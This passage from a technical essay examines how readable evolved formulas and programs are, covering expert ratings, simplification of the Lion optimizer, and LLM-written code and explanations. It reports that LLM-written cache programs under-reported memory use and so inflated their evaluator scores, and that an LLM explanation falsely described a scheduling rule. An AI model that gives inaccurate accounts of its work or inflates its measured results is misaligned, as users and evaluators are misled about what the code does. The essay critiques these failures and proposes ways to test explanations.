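| 8 | E2ET | 2.72 |

De Franca and colleagues describe uDSR's winning formula as comparatively simple and plausible. The formula was a weighted sum plus one term in which two variables interact.

#### Did her trust follow size?

The ranking can't show whether formulas stay legible as they grow, because size is already part of the final score. That score is the harmonic mean of accuracy, trust and simplicity, which gives extra weight to the lowest of the three. A formula that gets 8 for accuracy, 8 for trust and 2 for simplicity has an ordinary average of 6 but a harmonic mean of only 4. A long formula could therefore rank low even if the expert trusted it completely.

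Her ratings weren't independent of size either. She saw the simplicity score and R² along with the formula, the name of the search and graphs of the predictions. She might have trusted a formula because it was short, because its curve followed the data or because its terms made medical sense.

Formula size may not have decided the rankings on the COVID-19 data. PySR, QLattice and Bingo, which produced the simplest formulas on the benchmark's artificial problems, finished sixth, second and fifth. This is weak evidence, because a method that produces short formulas for one set of problems may produce long ones for another.

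The procedure was also difficult for the expert. De Franca and colleagues note that she first had to decide what she considered interpretable, and that such ad hoc ratings may distort the results. Comparing the formulas in pairs might have helped, but eight formulas would require 28 comparisons. A second expert might have rated the formulas differently.

Trust also differs from understanding. A reader may trust a formula that looks familiar without being able to say what it predicts when vaccinations double, and someone who understands a formula may distrust it because they can see what is wrong with it.

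### What a test of readers would need

The DataDIVER researchers come closest to assessing how legibility varies with program size. They found programs with lower Halstead effort easier to understand, but they were judging their own system's output.

Neither these grades nor the SRBench++ ratings measure whether an outsider can predict or explain what a program does. A better test would give readers several programs of different sizes for the same task and ask them to predict the output for new inputs, as Kim and colleagues did with groups of pictures in 2016. Readers could then predict how a change to the code would affect its score. This second question is needed because a reader with a calculator can work out each of c14's choices without knowing why the rule works.

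The choice of readers would matter too. *EvoMaestro* (2026), which presents a tool for following and steering an evolutionary run, notes that the tool's potential users include scientists who can judge ideas in their own field but may need help connecting them with the generated code. A biologist might lose track of a 100-line program that a programmer can follow easily, but might notice a biologically impossible assumption that the programmer misses. The studies so far have not shown at what program size either of them would lose track.

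### Can readers rely on names and comments?

Language models usually write descriptive names and comments, which random mutation can't produce. Wang and colleagues' prompt required descriptive names for the constants, one step per line and a comment on anything unusual. They also told the model that the score would depend partly on how understandable the program was to another scientist.

The score used Halstead effort, which ignores names and comments, so a program with misleading names could do as well as one with accurate names. Wang and colleagues also removed some comments by hand before publishing the programs, to make them easier to read.

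A variable name in their program for people can mislead readers. The program multiplies stored values by `q_decay_rate`, so a rate of 0.9 keeps 90% of a value, though a reader might expect it to remove 90%.

A less obvious case is the variable `last_agent_choice_one_hot`, which the program uses to make players tend to repeat moves. The paper describes this as a bias towards the player's own last move, but given how the published code stores moves, the variable appears to hold the move before that. When predicting round 10, the program would then favor the move from round 8, and a reader who relied on the variable's name would draw the wrong conclusion about how people play.

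Comments can be wrong in the same way. A comment in the EoH bin-packing rule describes an adjustment as a penalty for large bins, but the adjustment raises their scores.

*Vulcan* (2025) found a related error in code for managing a cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. The code has to choose which items to remove when the cache is full and report how many bytes of its own records it keeps for each item, because those records take up space in the cache. All fifty such programs written by a language model reported too few bytes.

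Suppose, for example, that each item takes 1,000 bytes and the program keeps another 50 bytes of records about it but reports only 10. A cache of a billion bytes can hold about 952,000 items, but the simulation would allow about 990,000, or 4% more. The evolved programs scored 3% to 5.1% better in the evaluator than a basic rule that throws out the oldest item first, but some of that improvement may have come from memory that didn't exist. The evaluator used the reported numbers, and people found the error only by inspecting the code.

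A second language model can help by describing the code, but it makes mistakes too. Pelleriti and colleagues used one to sort changes to programs into nine types, such as bug fixes and adjustments to constants. A person then labeled 200 of the changes without seeing the model's answers, and their labels matched the model's exactly for 74.5% of the changes. Many changes had more than one label, so some of the disagreements were only partial. Labeling a change is also easier than explaining why a whole program works.

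These cases don't show how often generated comments are wrong. A reader can test a comment by changing the line it describes and running the program again. This takes a few minutes for a ten-line program, but in a program of several hundred lines, readers will have to trust most of the comments without testing them.

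## Ways to keep the results short and clear, and their cost

Users can restrict a search to short or tidy results, simplify a result afterwards, or have a language model explain it. Restrictions may exclude good answers, simplification takes computing time or expert work, and an explanation may be wrong.

### Limits on the form of a result

The most common restriction is a maximum size, such as PySR's default of 30 nodes. Some researchers limit the depth of the expression tree instead. In *EvoSpeak*, Xu, Liu and Ong (2025) evolved rules for scheduling factory jobs with a maximum depth of eight. This is a loose limit, since a tree with eight levels can have 255 nodes.

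A tight size limit can lower the score. On Kepler's data, a limit of three nodes would rule out the power law, which needs five nodes. Users rarely know the right limit in advance. Xu and colleagues add that strict limits can make the candidates too similar, or discard useful pieces before the search has combined them.

Users can also choose which operations the search may use. Without cosine, for example, AI Feynman couldn't have returned its misleading formula for kinetic energy. Allowing fewer operations also makes the search faster. A 15-node tree has seven two-input operations, so allowing two kinds of operation instead of four reduces the number of trees by a factor of 2⁷, or 128. But a search without powers or square roots can't express the a^1.5 in Kepler's law, and would have to approximate it with a longer formula.

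PySR lets users forbid nesting one function inside another, to exclude formulas that are short but whose behavior is hard to predict. A ban on cosine inside cosine would have excluded AI Feynman's wrong answer, cos(cos θ), and kept the right one, cos² θ. But a similar ban on exponentials would exclude the Gompertz curve, a standard description of tumor growth that has one exponential inside another.

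Whether a restriction does harm depends on the problem. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for an optimizer, the rule that adjusts a neural network's weights during training. They left loops and conditions out of the programs because allowing them hadn't improved the results. They argue that earlier searches, which used small expression trees with fixed inputs, couldn't have found their optimizer, Lion, because those searches had no way to change how an optimizer stores information from past steps.

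### A skeleton with named parts

For programs, a skeleton can ask for several short functions with separate jobs. Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026), in *ImprovEvolve*, ask the language model for three: `generate_config` creates a starting solution, `improve` makes a solution better, and `perturb` changes it at random. A fixed loop combines them:

```
best = the best of several improved starting solutions
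repeat, with large changes first and small ones later:
    trial = improve(perturb(best, size of change))
    keep trial if it is no worse than best
```

One test was to pack 11 hexagons of side 1 into the smallest possible hexagon. Over three runs, ImprovEvolve averaged an outer side of 3.9261, compared with 3.9309 for a system that evolved a single program under the same conditions. ImprovEvolve also did better at making a function's overlap with itself resemble a flat block, averaging 0.9494 against 0.9430. Three runs are few, but both differences were statistically significant, the second only narrowly.

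The best program for 11 hexagons also set records for 12, 15 and 16, given more computing time. But the best single program produced overlapping hexagons when Kravatskiy and colleagues tried it on larger numbers of hexagons. The more orderly skeleton therefore improved the score in these tests. It is less general, however, because it suits problems where a program can improve a solution step by step, and all three problems in the study are of this kind.

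Kravatskiy and colleagues say that programs made of separate parts are easier for people and language models to interpret and debug, but they didn't test this on readers. An expert did improve the packings of 14, 17 and 23 hexagons with a few small edits. When Gemini 3 Pro made small edits to the same program, the packing of 11 hexagons got worse.

The `perturb` function in the hexagon program shows how short parts can help a reader. Before a large change, it swaps the positions and angles of two hexagons, which leaves the packing unchanged because the hexagons are identical. Yet a comment describes the swap as a way out of dead ends. A reader can spot this problem in a function of about ten lines, but could easily miss it in a long program.

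Clearer code doesn't make the object it finds clearer. An edited version of the evolved program started from AlphaEvolve's irregular overlap function and raised the score from 0.9610 to 0.9626, but the new function has 1.6 million steps instead of 50,000.

### Simplifying an equation afterwards

Some searches favor short candidates by penalizing length or making it a second objective, but their results may still contain redundant parts. The usual remedy is algebraic rewriting, in which a program applies rules such as replacing x + 0 with x. This takes little compute and, apart from rounding differences, leaves the predictions unchanged.

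However, a rule that shortens one formula can lengthen another. Expanding the brackets in 2.5 × (x + 1.2)² gives 2.5x² + 6x + 3.6, which has three fitted constants instead of two. *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* describes earlier tests in which SymPy, a widely used algebra package, sometimes increased the number of constants in formulas found by search.

Rewriting can also get stuck. The first of these formulas equals the last, but the way from one to the other leads through a longer formula:

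```
(x + 1) × (x + 1) − x × x            11 nodes
x × x + 2 × x + 1 − x × x            13 nodes
2 × x + 1                             5 nodes
```

A program that accepts only shorter versions would stop at the first line.

#### Keeping every version

Equality saturation avoids this problem by keeping all the versions it finds. *Target-Aware Implementation of Real Expressions* (2024) explains that each rule adds a new form to a shared store called an e-graph without removing the old one. When the rules produce nothing new, or time runs out, the program picks the best form from the store. "Best" can mean the fewest nodes or the fewest constants, so the same method can expand the brackets in one formula and keep them in another.

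Simplifying a formula with an e-graph takes memory and computing time. There are about 17.6 billion ways to order and bracket a sum of ten different terms. An e-graph stores shared parts once, so it can hold all these versions in about 57,000 entries. But a sum of 20 terms needs about 3.5 billion entries, so on long formulas the program has to stop early and may miss the shortest version.

In the tests where SymPy sometimes added constants, equality saturation removed almost all the redundant ones. Redundant constants can also prevent a search from fitting the constants correctly, according to *Improving Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression with Equality Graphs* (2025). In c1 × c2 × x, for example, 2 and 3, 1 and 6, and countless other pairs all give 6x. The paper also reports that only about 40% of the formulas a simple genetic search visited were unique.

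Recognizing duplicates also makes exhaustive search more practical. *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2024) used this method to reduce its search space to 80,407 distinct formulas for lengths up to 10 and about 1.08 million for length 12.

#### Accepting a small difference

Exact methods can't merge parts that are only nearly equal, such as the two square roots in Operon's SRBench++ formula. Aldeia developed an approximate method that could help here. It takes the numbers each branch of a formula produces on the data and computes a locality-sensitive hash, a short code that is usually the same for similar lists of numbers. If two branches have the same code, the program can replace the larger one with the smaller one.

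Suppose a formula contains sin(x) and the data cover only values of x from 0.1 to 0.3. In that range, sin(x) and x differ by at most 1.5%, so the program might replace sin(x) with x, as physicists do for a pendulum that swings only a little. But the shorter formula would be badly wrong outside the range of the data. At x = 3, for example, it gives 3, while sin(x) is 0.14.

Aldeia tested the method on six data sets. The thesis's English abstract reports simpler and more accurate models, but its Portuguese abstract reports simpler models with the same predictive performance. In both, the shorter formulas predicted no worse on data like those in the search. Neither abstract covers predictions far outside that range.

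All these methods make a formula easier to read, and often easier to predict, but they don't explain it.

### Trimming the Lion optimizer by hand

Lion is a good example of simplification because Chen and colleagues published both the program their search found and the version they derived from it. At each training step, the program takes a weight w, a gradient g (how the error changes with that weight), a learning rate lr, and two values, m and v, saved from the previous step. It returns an update, which the training loop subtracts from the weight, and new values of m and v. The function interp(x, y, a) is the weighted average (1 − a) × x + a × y.

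Here is the original program, with some variables renamed, the constants rounded, and notes on the lines that could go:

```
 1  g = clip(g, lr)            # makes little difference
 2  m = clip(m, lr)            # no effect
 3  a = sqrt(0.627)            # no effect
 4  b = sign(v)                # no effect
 5  b = v - v                  # no effect
 6  g = arcsin(g)              # makes little difference
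 7  m = interp(g, v, 0.9)
 8  s = m * m                  # first part of sign(m)
 9  v = interp(g, m, 1.109)
10  a = tanh(a)                # no effect
11  lr = lr * 0.000217
12  update = m * lr
13  s = sqrt(s)                # second part of sign(m)
14  update = update / s        # third part of sign(m)
15  decay = lr * 0.460
16  s = square(s)              # no effect
17  decay = decay * w
18  m = cosh(update)           # no effect on the next step
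19  lr = tan(1.457)            # no effect
20  update = update + decay
21  lr = cos(a)                # no effect
```

Eight of the 21 lines compute values that never reach the output. For example, lines 3, 10 and 21 build up a number that nothing uses. Software can find such lines by tracing which lines each output depends on. Line 18 is harder to rule out because it sets m, which carries over to the next step. But line 7 overwrites m there before the old value can affect anything.

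Chen and colleagues allowed useless lines in programs during the search because a later mutation might make them useful. Towards the end, about 70% of the lines had no effect, so removing them made the programs about three times shorter on average.

The remaining cuts needed judgment. Lines 8, 13 and 14 divide m by √(m × m), which gives 1 for a positive m and −1 for a negative one, so a single sign function can replace them. Chen and colleagues dropped lines 1 and 6 after they found that quality did not drop without them. The arcsine hardly changes small numbers, and at 0.01 the difference is less than 0.002%.

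Lines 7 and 9 allow a further saving. Substituting the first into the second gives

```
new v = 0.002 × g + 0.998 × old v
```

so one average can do the work of two, and the program no longer has to save m. Chen and colleagues describe the combined constant as about 0.99, and Lion uses 0.99. The difference is larger than it looks, because an average with 0.998 reflects roughly the last 560 steps and one with 0.99 the last 100. Lion is therefore a slightly different optimizer from the one the search found, and it needed tests of its own.

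This is the final version, in which m is the one saved value:

```
update = interp(g, m, 0.9)     # mix the new gradient with the memory
update = sign(update)          # keep only the direction, +1 or -1
m = interp(g, m, 0.99)         # bring the memory up to date
decay = w * strength           # pull large weights towards zero
update = update + decay
update = update * lr
```

A reader can work through a step in their head. If the gradient is 0.5 and the memory is −0.1, the mix is 0.05 − 0.09 = −0.04, which has sign −1. Without the decay, the weight then rises by exactly the learning rate.

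#### What the trimming gained and where it had to stop

Lion stores one value per weight, while AdamW, the standard optimizer, stores two. In one test with an image model, AdamW needed at least 16 chips and Lion needed 8. Simplifying the program by hand took mostly expert time, on top of about 3,000 chip-days for the search. Chen and colleagues list the need for manual simplification as a limitation of their method. Part of this work can be automated by continuing the evolution with only deletions and changes allowed, not new lines.

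Further trimming made Lion worse. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, for two model sizes. The last row is for a version that uses a single average for both the update and the memory.

| Optimizer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 78.89% | 80.12% |
| Lion | 79.46% | 80.77% |
| Lion with a single average | 78.19% | 79.90% |

The second average looks redundant, but without it Lion falls behind AdamW. Reading the code wouldn't have been enough to predict this.

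Nobody has fully explained why Lion works. Chen and colleagues suggest that keeping only the sign adds noise, which helps a network do well on new data. In one test, a network trained with Lion made more errors on its training images than one trained with AdamW, but was about two percentage points more accurate on new ones. The result fits their suggestion but doesn't rule out other explanations.

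Lion is clear, but its advantage over AdamW is less certain. In its developers' tests, Lion did well on images, but language models of up to 7.5 billion weights predicted text from a very large data set equally well with either optimizer. Lion probably has no advantage with small batches of training examples either. *Navigating LLM Valley*, a 2026 survey of optimizers, describes Lion as compact and interpretable, but says that optimizers found on small tasks need especially careful testing across model sizes before anyone relies on them for large language models.

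### Explanations written by a language model

Some rules are still long after simplification, but a language model can describe them in words. EvoSpeak uses ChatGPT 4.0 to turn the best evolved rule into a plain-language report. Its rules assign jobs to ten machines as new jobs arrive, and each combines quantities such as queue length or a job's slack (its spare time) into a priority score. The language model also writes new rules for the search to start from, based on existing ones.

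With its starting rules, EvoSpeak did significantly better than ordinary genetic programming in three of six single-goal tests and about equally well in the others. In one test, it reduced the average time a job spent in the factory from 571 to 565 units. But its starting rules tended to be longer than random ones, so a reader may need the explanations even more.

Xu and colleagues set out to assess the explanations for clarity, usefulness and faithfulness to the rules. Their published results include no score for faithfulness and no test with readers. They show a sample report, which the language model wrote about existing rules before the search. According to the report, the following rule uses slack and transport times:

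```
max(max(T, P), P)
    × (min(max(N, Q + T), max(T, P)) + (W + T))
    × max(min(max(L, T), W), P)
```

T is the transport time, P and Q are the processing times of this operation and the next, N is the number of operations left, and W and L measure the work and the number of operations in the queue. The formula contains neither the slack nor the due date, so this part of the explanation is false.

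Another formula in the report contains a quantity minus itself, which is always 0, and a quantity divided by itself, which is always 1 in this system. The report describes the formula as balancing waiting time, job weight and remaining work, without mentioning that parts cancel out. Simplifying a rule before asking the language model to explain it would make such mistakes less likely. Newer models may make fewer of them, but a reader still can't tell whether an explanation is true just because it sounds plausible.

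#### How to test an explanation

The easiest test is to compare the quantities in the explanation with those in the simplified formula. This would have caught the error about slack, but it would miss an explanation that names the right quantities and gets their effects wrong.

A researcher can test an explanation of a rule by changing one quantity at a time and running the rule. To test the explanation that jobs with little slack go first, the researcher would vary the slack of 1,000 jobs, keep everything else fixed and count how often the rule's choice changes, which would be zero times for the formula above.

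A test with people would show whether they can predict the rule's choices from the explanation. Each reader would see the explanation without the formula, then say which job the rule would choose in each of 100 pairs. Someone who guessed would get between 40 and 60 right about 96% of the time, so a score of 75 would be clearly better than chance. At 30 seconds a pair, the test would take each reader 50 minutes.

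Readers might also score well by using common sense, such as always choosing the shorter job, so the test should include many pairs where the obvious choice is wrong. Another group should receive an explanation of a different rule. If both groups score equally well, readers haven't learned anything specific about the rule from its explanation.

An explanation of why a rule works should also predict where the rule will fail, which is a harder test. Herrmann and Pallez's explanation of the bin-packing rule c12 passes this test, because it correctly implies that the rule will do worse on short lists. Researchers could test a language model's explanation the same way, by having the model predict the conditions in which the rule will do badly before anyone runs it there.
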